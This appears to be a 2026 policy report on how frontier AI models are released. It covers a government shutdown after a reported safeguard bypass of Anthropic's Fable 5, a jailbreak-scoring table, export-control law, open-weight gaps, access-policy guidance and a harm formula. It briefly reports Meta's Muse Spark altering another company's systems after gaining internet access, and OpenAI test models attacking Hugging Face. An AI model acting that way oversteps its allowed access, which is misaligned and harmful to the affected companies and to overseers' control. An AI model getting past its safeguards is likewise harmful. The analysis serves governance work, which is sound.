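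The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the report with Amazon and the government. It trained a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

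Anthropic also made four sets of commitments to the government:

- For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give officials earlier access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
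- It will provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic doesn't specify which of these steps the government required. Access to the safeguards goes beyond the executive order, which mentions only access to models. This access is useful because testing a model without its safeguards shows what it can do, but not how much of that ability the public could use.

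A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, while the public still had neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. Protect Democracy alleges that the government has not published the names of the first organisations or the criteria for choosing them.

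### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone at launch. At the government's request, it instead began on 26 June with what it called a "limited preview for a small group of trusted partners". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said the company was working towards general availability as fast as it could. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

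The government got this delay without an export-control order and before agencies had finished the framework, which was due by 1 August. OpenAI staged its release at the government's request, two weeks after the shutdown of Fable 5 had shown what might follow a refusal.

Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote that it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent a list. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical intelligence firm Stratfor, describes them as entities the federal government had vetted. Government records support Stratfor's account. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an index of withheld documents lists messages telling AI labs which partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials drew the names from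 confidential customer lists they had received. The earliest message is dated 25 June, the day before both the GPT-5.6 preview and the partial return of Mythos 5, but the index doesn't identify the model.

The 12-day preview of GPT-5.6 was about as long as the gap between Z.AI's announcement of GLM-5.3 and its release of the weights, but it carried less risk because OpenAI could have extended the preview or withdrawn the model afterwards. The public can't tell what either delay achieved. The government has published no test results for GPT-5.6 and no explanation of what changed between 26 June and 8 July.

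### Whether the shutdown was proportionate

The administration saw the bypass as a grave risk. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a highly credible partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated it, and that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the government asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

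Anthropic says the bypass gave access to routine defensive work that its safeguards blocked only as a precaution. It ran the same tasks on other models, and several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the marginal risk of this particular result was close to zero, because an attacker could have got it from a model that is free to download.

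Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence about the reported result but weaker evidence about the bypass. A technique that produces something harmless once might produce something worse when a more skilled person uses it. Officials also knew that Fable 5 shared an underlying model with Mythos 5, so a serious failure of the safeguards would have exposed much greater capabilities than Haiku's. They had to decide before anyone had finished checking. They could reverse a mistaken shutdown because Anthropic hosted the model, but they could not have reversed a successful attack.

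The three-part test that Mougan and colleagues take from EU law doesn't bind the Commerce Department, but it helps to separate the issues.

*Suitability.* The order stopped people from using the bypass because nobody could use the model. As written, however, it would have cut off a hospital's security team in Canada while leaving Fable 5 open to American criminals. Restricting access by nationality is reasonable if the concern is foreign intelligence services, but it is poorly suited to a jailbreak that anybody could try.

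*Necessity.* Anthropic could have sent all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 for two weeks and kept Fable 5 available for everything else. If Sacks is right that the company refused to fix the problem, the government had already tried a milder approach, but it could still have ordered a narrower restriction. The order was hardest to justify for Mythos 5, because the Amazon report concerned Fable 5's safeguards and only vetted partners had Mythos 5, which they were using to find and repair flaws. Rozenshtein notes that barring foreign employees also risked keeping some of Anthropic's researchers from working on the fix.

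Customers around the world lost access for 19 days to a model they had begun to build on. The government gained a better classifier and more access for its testers, though part of that gain is doubtful if Anthropic is right about the bypass. The Commerce Department had treated the old safeguards as inadequate, but according to Anthropic, the department's own testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

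On the public evidence, the government had good reason to ask for a short pause while experts checked the report, but not to issue an order this broad. That judgement could change if the government published evidence that the bypass gave access to more dangerous abilities. The government's motives are also harder to assess because the Pentagon was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the government acted without a formal test or an agreed threshold, and only after customers had the model.

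Anthropic has since proposed four criteria for scoring jailbreaks and is developing them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. These criteria would have made the June dispute easier to resolve.

| Criterion | A high score means | What the June dispute was about |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes the user well beyond existing tools | Anthropic reports no gain over weaker models; Sacks described a cyber weapon |
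| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Anthropic calls the bypass narrow |
| Ease of weaponisation | Little skill or effort turns the result into an attack | Anthropic says the work was defensive; Sacks implies the opposite |
| Discoverability | Anyone can easily obtain the technique | Neither side's published case turned on this |

The first criterion measures marginal risk, and an independent tester could have checked it within days by giving the same tasks to other models. The criteria have no agreed weights or cut-off, so a government and a developer could still disagree over what score justifies a shutdown, but they would at least know what they disagreed about.

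### Is using a model remotely an export?

The Commerce Department relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement at once, without public consultation. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, nobody had previously enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He found the legal framework plausible on its face but thought much depended on what the government was controlling.

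He considers three things that could count as the export. The model's weights fit the rules best, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when someone uses an API, so controlling them would affect few people other than the company's foreign employees. The model's answers could also count as technology if they contain information needed to develop something the rules already control, such as software for cyberattacks. The third possibility is that using the model is itself an export. The order needed a reading like this to reach ordinary customers.

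Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on the third theory. Under the regulations, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But the bureau has said that potential access alone doesn't count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Fable users send and receive text without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code.

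The government could reply that access amounts to a slow release of the model, because a rival can train a copy on its answers. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Skilled people can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude that version from the rule on releases to foreigners. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing ordinary software a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make access to a model one.

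The two provisions cited in the letter raise further problems. One covers military-intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to foreign nationals from every country and named no military-intelligence use. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, which is more relevant but still requires an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later.

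If these doubts are sound, export law is poorly suited to proportionate release. It is strongest when a company sends weights abroad and weakest when the company keeps them and answers questions over a network. It also fits published weights poorly, because the regulations exempt software that has already spread widely. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints. Other federal powers may also be limited. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government little room to regulate open-weight models.

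### The dispute over de facto licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. He concedes that no single step created it. But the government shut down one company's models, asked a second company to limit its launch, and later let that launch go ahead. In his view, these steps together mean that the executive branch decides which models may be released, when, and who gets them first. He thinks the framework is "voluntary" in name only, because any developer that considers refusing will remember what happened to Fable 5.

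The administration can cite clause 3(c) and the order of events to argue that it has not imposed licensing. The Commerce Department acted on a specific report about a model already on sale, rather than punishing Anthropic for skipping a review, and lifted the controls within three weeks. OpenAI agreed to a request. A true licensing law would make it illegal to release a model without permission, and no federal statute does that.

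The difference would become clear if a developer declined the review, released a capable model and suffered no consequences. Until then, Conner's description seems fair for large American companies that host their models. They depend on the government for contracts and goodwill, and a surprise shutdown harms them far more than a few weeks' delay. The system may still protect safety less reliably than real licensing, since a developer willing to take the risk could skip the review and an official could waive it without telling anyone.

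Both sides of the Fable 5 dispute accept that a government may sometimes need to stop a release. In an essay published days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Conner proposes that Congress give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure and court review. He warns that under the current arrangement a president could favour one company's model over a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election, without the public knowing.

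### Muse Spark 1.2 and the gap for open weights

The executive order doesn't exempt open weights, but the framework apparently does. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as a review of certain models "that don’t release their code to the public". MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group, after some officials suggested that the government might restrict Chinese open models. He thinks the campaign was right to oppose a ban but went too far if it also won an exemption from safety review.

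MacCarthy's main example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1 was a closed model that Meta offered through an API from 9 July. During cybersecurity testing by an outside firm, a misconfiguration gave the model access to the internet, and the model altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, when it was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argued that publishing the weights gave Meta no reason to test version 1.2 less rigorously than version 1.1.

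Meta carried out the plan on 15 October, when it published the model as Muse Spark Open, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, and Meta advertises it for coding and agentic work on Apple desktop computers. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that Meta gave the model extra safety training and found that it met the thresholds in the company's internal risk framework.

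The second assurance is stronger than the first because users can undo safety training. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced support for fine-tuning the model on the day of its release. A finding that the model's abilities fall below a danger threshold would be more likely to hold after such changes, provided that Meta also tested maliciously fine-tuned versions, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But Meta set the thresholds and judged the result. A government review would have provided a second opinion while Meta could still act on it.

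Opponents of including open models reply that a review would be pointless because users can remove the safeguards the government approves. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove closed models' safeguards, through fine-tuning or by training another model on the closed model's answers, but overlooks that a provider can delete harmful fine-tunes from its own servers. A better answer is that the government's benchmark measures cyber capability, which remains after the safeguards are removed. The test is therefore at least as informative for open weights as for an API, and for open weights it has to come before release.

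Deciding what to do after a bad test result is harder. MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail. Critics reply that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy points out that most people get models from hosting sites such as Hugging Face or run them on the servers of a few American cloud companies, and US law can reach both. A ban would therefore reduce casual misuse but do little against a foreign group with its own computers. A request to wait could entirely prevent a release by an American developer that hasn't yet published its weights, but it might have no effect on a Chinese developer, which is why MacCarthy hopes for cooperation with Beijing.

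The exclusion also gives developers a bad incentive. A company with a model just above the cyber threshold faces up to 30 days of government testing, negotiations over partners and a possible sudden shutdown if it offers an API, but apparently none of these if it publishes the weights. Most such companies will still prefer to sell access for commercial reasons, but a proportionate system would require more evidence for publishing weights than for offering an API, because publishing weights is harder to reverse.

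### What the government has disclosed by December

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete and acknowledged that it was unclassified, but declined to describe its contents. Protect Democracy requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement it had reached with the group that month.

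The government's letter of 30 October at least shows what exists. Bot Mutiny reports that officials found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page:

- a seven-page document dated 31 July, called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models";
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government identifies as the record covering its legal authority;
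- 28 messages to AI labs, dated from 25 June to 17 September, naming the partners cleared for early access.

The government argues that releasing the framework could gravely damage national security, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August that it was unclassified. The government also treats the partners' names as confidential commercial information. The messages suggest that officials were still clearing partners in mid-September, six weeks after finishing the framework, so the scheme apparently did not end with GPT-5.6.

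Much else about the system was still unclear in October. In *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has access to its text, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for testing as well as diplomacy. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and a ban on sharing would remove one of the few outside checks on what American companies and officials say about them.

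Secrecy also gives large developers a competitive advantage, because they have seen terms that smaller rivals can't prepare for. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that groups on the left and right want the framework published. A security firm that hopes to become a trusted partner doesn't know how to qualify or whom to ask, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI publish the conditions for their own vetted programmes.

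Protect Democracy is asking for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants, and the process and criteria for granting access. It isn't asking for the benchmark, which there are good reasons to keep secret. A published test of hacking ability could help attackers and would let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. Publishing the terms and criteria would reveal nothing about how to attack a computer, and developers would know before launch what evidence the government expects and how long the review will take.

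## Published guidance on who should get which access

The White House has not published its criteria for deciding who gets early access to a powerful model. Four other groups have published voluntary advice on the same kind of decision. One way to test that advice against the releases of 2025 and 2026 is to ask whether Z.AI could have used it to judge if 11 days was long enough, or whether Anthropic could have used it to decide whom to admit to Mythos.

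### Responsible Access Policies

Edward Kembery, who with Bucknall and Simpson criticised the law for ignoring access modes, also proposed a remedy that companies could adopt themselves. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, ask each developer to add a Responsible Access Policy to its safety framework. The policy needs at least three things:

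1. tests of what the model can do in each access mode;
2. an assessment of the risk from each category of user;
3. advance commitments on when the company will grant or withdraw a given mode for a given group.

The tests should cover chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy itself and keep running unaided. They should also measure how much each mode of access helps people bypass safeguards to make child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, or disinformation. A user profile covers a group's goals, money, time and skill at getting results from a model. Profiles go out of date because novices can do more once experts share good prompts and agent software online.

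The commitments cover "roll-forward" decisions, which widen access, and "roll-back" decisions, which withdraw it. Before offering any mode, the company should have a clear safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the release is safe enough. It should decide beforehand how strong the test results must be and who is accountable for the decision. Its report on each decision should include the circumstances in which the company would change that decision.

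Kembery and Reed want companies to make these commitments early because they may have an incentive to give too much access. A wider access mode can bring in more paying customers even if it also helps criminals. They also treat excessive caution as harmful, since it can delay safety research, block useful products and leave decisions about AI to fewer people. A company that followed their advice would therefore have to justify refusing access as well as granting it.

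The requirement to state what would change a decision would have helped in 2026, when OpenAI's customers waited 12 days for GPT-5.6 without knowing what had to happen first. But the companies would write these policies themselves, and could make them as vague as the frameworks that California's law permits. Kembery and Reed warn that a badly run policy could also weaken support for legislation without making access safer.

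### The Access Assessment Matrix

Kembery and Reed suggest that companies record their decisions in a matrix of user groups and access modes. Each cell's rating ranges from strong evidence that the access would be safe and highly beneficial, through a need for more research, to evidence that it would be undesirable. Their own ratings are hypothetical examples. This report's table keeps their rows and columns but replaces each rating with a question, drawn from the cases so far, that a developer would need evidence to answer.

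| | Chat interface | Sampling API (an ordinary API) | Fine-tuning API | Model weights (download) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and AI safety institutes | Do filters hide what testers need to see? | Do usage limits leave room for thorough tests? | Can testers bring out the model's full abilities? | Can the institute protect the file from state-backed thieves? |
| Trusted auditors and partnerships | Is chat enough for a proper audit? | Could someone steal or resell the access? | Who can use the modified versions afterwards? | Is each recipient's security as good as the developer's? |
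| Research community | How much legitimate work do filters block? | What could an impostor automate before the developer noticed? | How often does screening miss harmful training data? | Which studies need the weights, and who might leak them? |
| Public release | How often do novices get past the safeguards? | How much does automation increase abuse? | How cheaply can someone train away refusals? | Would the most dangerous modified version be acceptable? |

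To decide whether to give researchers fine-tuning access, for example, a developer would need to know what the model can do after someone with a typical laboratory's skills and budget has retrained it. It would also need to estimate how many applicants might be impostors and measure how often its screening catches harmful training data. To judge the benefits, it would need examples of valuable studies that researchers can't do with prompts alone. If the evidence is unclear, Kembery and Reed suggest a sustained trial through a secure, closely monitored API.

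The cells are interdependent. A developer that publishes the weights has effectively given every group every kind of access. A download meant for researchers can become public, as Meta's LLaMA did. Kembery and Reed also point to research on stealing a hosted model's weights by querying it, so even the API cells may include some of the risk of a download.

The matrix has no row for the company's own staff, although Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson treat staff as an access group. That omission looks more serious after July 2026, when OpenAI models still in testing attacked Hugging Face. A developer would also need a separate matrix for each field of risk, because a single rating hides differences between fields. Anthropic, for example, lifts its cyber safeguards for an approved penetration tester but leaves the biology safeguards on.

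### Who has duties once the weights are public

Kembery and Reed address the developer, which loses most of its control over a model when it publishes the weights. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, considers what everyone else can do. Its *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which resulted from an April 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub, lists 15 measures for preventing, detecting and responding to harm. The "value chain" is the series of organisations that bring a model to its users.

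| Role | What it does with an open model | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model adapter | Fine-tunes the model for a purpose | Add safeguards suited to that purpose; preserve or strengthen the original ones; help to test the result |
| Hosting service | Offers the model for download, or runs it for customers | Act on reports about harmful models; check their documentation; monitor use directly when it runs the model; decide when to stop hosting |
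| Application developer | Builds a product on the model | Filter outputs; label AI-made content; watch for misuse; suspend offenders |

The original developer still has duties before release, such as filtering training data, testing the model and trying to build durable safeguards. Partnership on AI reports a suggestion that open models should meet a higher standard in these tests than closed ones.

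Its main example is sexual images of real people made without their consent. The developer can screen the training data, and anyone who adapts the model can add a filter. A hosting service can remove models tailored to making such images, an app can detect the images and let users report them, and a social network can limit their spread. These measures work partly because the abuser usually wants to share the image, which brings in a company that can act. Someone who uses a downloaded model to plan a cyberattack may not need an adapted model, an app or a social network. Preventing that kind of harm depends almost entirely on what the developer does before release and how well the targets defend themselves.

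Hosting services have limited power even over the models they list. They enforce their rules through penalties on user accounts, which work better on people who upload models than on those who download them. Reviewing every model before it goes online would slow developers who publish frequent revisions, and might turn a neutral platform into a publisher. Licences that forbid harmful uses can also lead users to choose a less restricted and less safe model.

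In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI now proposes that governments require developers, companies that run models for others, businesses that offer AI products, and users to secure the systems they control. Such a rule would help against careless operators, but a criminal running a private copy of a model would ignore it.

The Partnership on AI's earlier deployment guidance, from October 2023, varies with a model's capability and type of release. It advises developers to begin with "staged rollouts and restricted access" if a model can learn by itself beyond the level of current AI, or can act directly in the world, for example by running commands online. In 2023 these criteria singled out unusual models. By October 2026 Meta was advertising an open model for agentic work on desktop computers, so the second criterion now covers a large share of the leading models and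 no longer helps developers tell which need the most caution.

### An API first, then the weights

With so many organisations involved, each may assume that another has done the testing. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), published by the University of California, Berkeley, applies NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to general-purpose models. Under the profile, an organisation should take on a task if it has enough information and ability to do it, or substantially more than others in the chain. A company that adapts a model for hospitals should therefore test the model's medical advice, while the original developer should test for weapons knowledge.

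The profile also gives the most direct advice on the order of release. Developers of models above, at or near the frontier should first keep them closed or offer them through an API or similar controlled access. They should publish the weights only if "no substantial risks or harms have emerged over a sufficient time period", with suitable testing, and they have enough confidence in their risk management. Models above the frontier need the longest and deepest evaluation.

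A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can define "the frontier" as the best other open models. By that standard, GLM-5.3 was above the frontier at building cyberattacks in August 2026, although it was far behind the best closed models. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI compares open models with closed ones, so it would call for less testing of the same skill. The Berkeley comparison with other open models seems better here, because it shows whether a release would give attackers a capability they could not already download.

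Barrett and colleagues give several precedents. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and offered GPT-3 through an API. Meta gave full access to its OPT-175B model only to researchers, for non-commercial work. xAI released Grok-1 in stages before publishing its weights, but Barrett and colleagues did not know what safety testing it had done between stages. A developer can follow the recommended order without learning anything about the model from the earlier stages.

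If a model spends six months behind an API and no serious harm follows, the reason may be that the API's filters worked. To justify publishing the weights, the developer needs evidence about the model without those filters, for example from hostile fine-tuning or from Toh and Jain's trial fine-tuning service. The developer can still use ordinary API traffic to learn what people try to do with the model.

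The profile also follows NIST in advising developers to safely stop development and deployment while catastrophic risks are present. It asks them to document which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they did. OpenAI's paper does not compare publishing the gpt-oss weights with hosting the same model. If OpenAI had documented its options this way, outsiders might have seen that comparison.

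### Tiers, verified downloads and sandboxes

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a tiered system in which most models could remain open and only frontier models above a safety threshold would need narrower access. *Beyond the Binary* assigns the job of developing thresholds and test methods to government AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. One possible template is the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly assesses whether new technology affects the treaty that the organisation oversees.

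The argument for common thresholds starts from two companies' decisions in 2025. Anthropic had flagged its hosted model Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 with few constraints, though the model scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure weapons risk, as the proposal acknowledges, so they can't establish that R1 was equally dangerous. But the companies treated apparently similar models very differently, and outsiders had no shared test for judging either decision.

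Experts may struggle to agree on thresholds even when they accept the same facts. Reports by the US National Academies and RAND both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat without substantial human expertise. The National Academies concentrated on specialised biological design tools, while RAND warned that general language models were rapidly approaching expert performance. Someone who relied on the National Academies report might set a much higher threshold for a chatbot than someone who relied on the RAND report.

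The proposal compares its vetted downloads for researchers to dbGaP and the UK Biobank, biomedical databases open only to approved users who must meet security standards. The comparison works for checking applicants but less well for leaks, because leaked health records mainly harm the people described in them, whereas anyone can use a leaked model against anyone else. The Centre for Future Generations has itself written that applying the idea to AI "would require careful new design".

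It also proposes sandboxes, isolated environments where researchers can experiment on a model without receiving the raw weights. For a dangerous model, a sandbox seems a better default than a verified download, since the host can log the work and end access. A sandbox could in principle allow fine-tuning and inspection of the model's internals, which an ordinary API does not. Its drawbacks are the cost of running it and the power it gives the host. A researcher investigating a developer's safety claims might not want that developer to watch every experiment, so a university or government institute would sometimes be a better host. Kembery and Reed's matrix would need an extra column for sandboxes.

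The proposal accepts that some future models may be too capable to release safely at any tier of openness, which would leave most of the world without access to them. Barrett and colleagues, by contrast, describe controlled access mainly as a stage before publication. A developer that has promised its users open weights should decide early which view it holds, because it may have to break that promise.

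### What the companies' own frameworks contain

In 2024, Kembery and Reed found that company safety frameworks lacked, among other things, criteria for each access mode, a definition of a trusted user, and rules for withdrawing access.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) was still current when the company updated its policy page on 2 December. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". The policy doesn't define a trusted user, set criteria by access mode or specify when a trusted user would lose access.

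One of its recommendations to the whole industry nevertheless affects open weights. It says that a developer whose model is above that weapons threshold should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the developer's products or by stealing the weights. Publishing the weights would give everyone the same access as stealing them, so a developer that did this could meet the recommendation only by showing that having the model, without any external safeguards, does not add significantly to the danger.

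The change log for Anthropic's policy shows that the October 2024 version set different requirements for different groups of users. Systems for general access had to pass intensive red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards, while internal use and access for "sufficiently trusted users" required access controls and monitoring. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. None of the four capability thresholds in the current version is specifically about hacking, although hacking was the reason Anthropic restricted Mythos.

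Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program defines a trusted user and sets rules for withdrawing access, which fills two of the three gaps, but only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, but apparently not changes to the programme.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, to let safety and security measures keep up. In its policy, Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" even outside the scenarios it lists, but it does not specify what would end such a pause. Kembery and Reed's conditions for changing a decision would cover when to end it.

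**OpenAI.** The framework that Kembery and Reed examined mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but had no criteria for choosing those parties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets California's law and the EU code, has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) described its older Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. In August the company was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

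The terms of OpenAI's Daybreak programme now give a working definition of a trusted user and rules for suspending access. Daybreak also shows how a capability threshold can affect access. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Only Daybreak's higher tier loosens the safeguards on the current Astra model.

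In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's safeguards among research, internal deployment and external deployment. It therefore treats staff access separately, unlike the matrix. But external deployment is a single category, so a release team can't use these divisions alone to choose between a fine-tuning API and downloadable weights.

**Google DeepMind.** Kembery and Reed found that the company's 2024 framework did not address how a model's risk category might vary with the style of access. Their finding is two years old and does not cover later versions.

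In 2024 Meta's chief executive said the company would not open-source a model after a "qualitative change" in its abilities if doing so felt irresponsible. Kembery and Reed noted that Meta had not explained how it would decide. Meta later adopted a safety framework, but *Beyond the Binary* observed in July 2025 that the company had released Llama 4 without a public assessment against that framework, which did not commit Meta to publish one. In October 2026 Meta reported that Muse Spark Open met its internal thresholds. This is more than it disclosed for Llama 4, but the reported result does not give others a rule they could apply.

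Since 2024, guidance has progressed most on how to define trusted users and revoke their access. Anthropic and OpenAI had to write these rules once they began admitting thousands of applicants. They had no similar pressure to explain when they would publish weights, because neither offers its leading models for download.

### Questions a release team would still have

Suppose a developer has a model that would be the best open model at cyberattacks but is worse at them than the closed ones. The published recommendations start with offering the model in a controlled form and testing it more thoroughly before releasing the weights, but they differ on what to do next.

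| Guidance | Which models should start with controlled access | When the weights may follow | Who counts as trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kembery and Reed | Those for which the evidence is unclear | When the evidence supports it, after a "sustained period" of monitoring | The company must define this |
| Partnership on AI | Those that learn by themselves beyond current AI or act directly in the world | When adequate safeguards exist | A small group of "trusted partners" comes first |
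| Barrett and colleagues | Those above, at or near the frontier | After "sufficient" time and confidence | Precedents include academic, government and industry researchers |
| *Beyond the Binary* | Frontier models above a safety threshold | Possibly never, for some models | Credentialed researchers |

Published guidance conflicts on whether to judge a model against other open models or against a fixed risk threshold. Under Barrett and colleagues' Berkeley advice on staged release, a model needs less caution once better open models are available, even though it is no safer than before. Under a fixed threshold, it stays restricted until safeguards or society's defences improve. The Berkeley advice partly combines the two tests, since it also calls for developers to set limits on unacceptable risk.

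The guidance also conflicts on letting vetted users download model weights. *Beyond the Binary* treats this as a form of restricted access, while the Partnership on AI warns that weights can leak even from a small group.

The team would also lack numerical guidance for almost every decision. None of the four documents sets a maximum cyber score for open weights or a length for the hosted stage. Z.AI could have called 11 days "sufficient", and a critic could have disagreed, without either contradicting the text. The Partnership on AI acknowledged in 2024 that thresholds weighing against open release "are not yet articulated". The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework of November 2026 added coloured zones but still no values.

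The guidance also lacks a method for weighing benefits against risks. Kembery and Reed want developers to consider both in every cell, but they don't explain how to decide whether a cell should be green when, for example, a download would help 500 laboratories and also one criminal group.

The guidance barely covers the practical problems of withdrawing access. Kembery and Reed suggest reducing the burden on users who lose a mode of access, but they don't specify how much notice to give or who should hear appeals. Anthropic's customers had no time to prepare when they lost Fable 5 for 19 days in June. A developer could plan for this by naming a fallback model in its contracts and setting a notice period for non-emergency withdrawals.

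## A proposed calculation of risk by access mode

None of the published guidance sets a numerical limit on the risk that each access mode may carry. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a calculation that could help set one. The calculation starts with an estimate of the harm attackers would do in a year with a model on a public API, then multiplies it by a factor that depends on the release condition and the type of attacker. A developer can compare the result with a limit, and could in principle use it to fill in an Access Assessment Matrix.

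Anterola and colleagues mainly aim to give AI companies common minimum thresholds. They call their values illustrative and warn against using the calculation to determine release decisions. They give dollar figures only for cyberattacks, because they found too little evidence to do the same for biological weapons.

### The formula and the attacker types

The calculation starts from attack pathways, such as phishing or ransomware against large companies. For pathway j, the expected harm in a year is:

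E[Hⱼ] = Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ

N is the number of attempts, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the average loss from a success. The harm due to AI is the difference between harm with AI and harm without it, summed over the pathways:

ΔE[H] = Σⱼ (E[Hⱼ with AI] − E[Hⱼ without AI])

This sum describes a model on a public API. For any other release condition r, Anterola and colleagues multiply each pathway's AI-enabled harm by an exposure factor, s:

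sᵣⱼ = Aᵣⱼ × Cᵣⱼ × Tᵣⱼ × Dᵣⱼ + Lᵣⱼ

- A, actor access, is the share of attackers of that type who can get hold of the model.
- C, capability retention, is how much of the model's ability they can use despite its safeguards.
- T, throughput, is how much work they can do with it, given any limits on volume.
- D, detection failure, is the share of misuse that monitoring fails to stop.
- L, leakage, is exposure that bypasses these controls, for example through stolen weights.

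The five attacker types (AT1 to AT5) are adapted from a RAND scale for groups that might try to steal a model's weights. The public API is the reference point, so its factor is always 1.

| Attacker type | Typical attacks | Open weights | Public API | API with safety filters | Trusted API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: low-skilled individuals who make many attempts | Phishing, off-the-shelf malware | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.001 |
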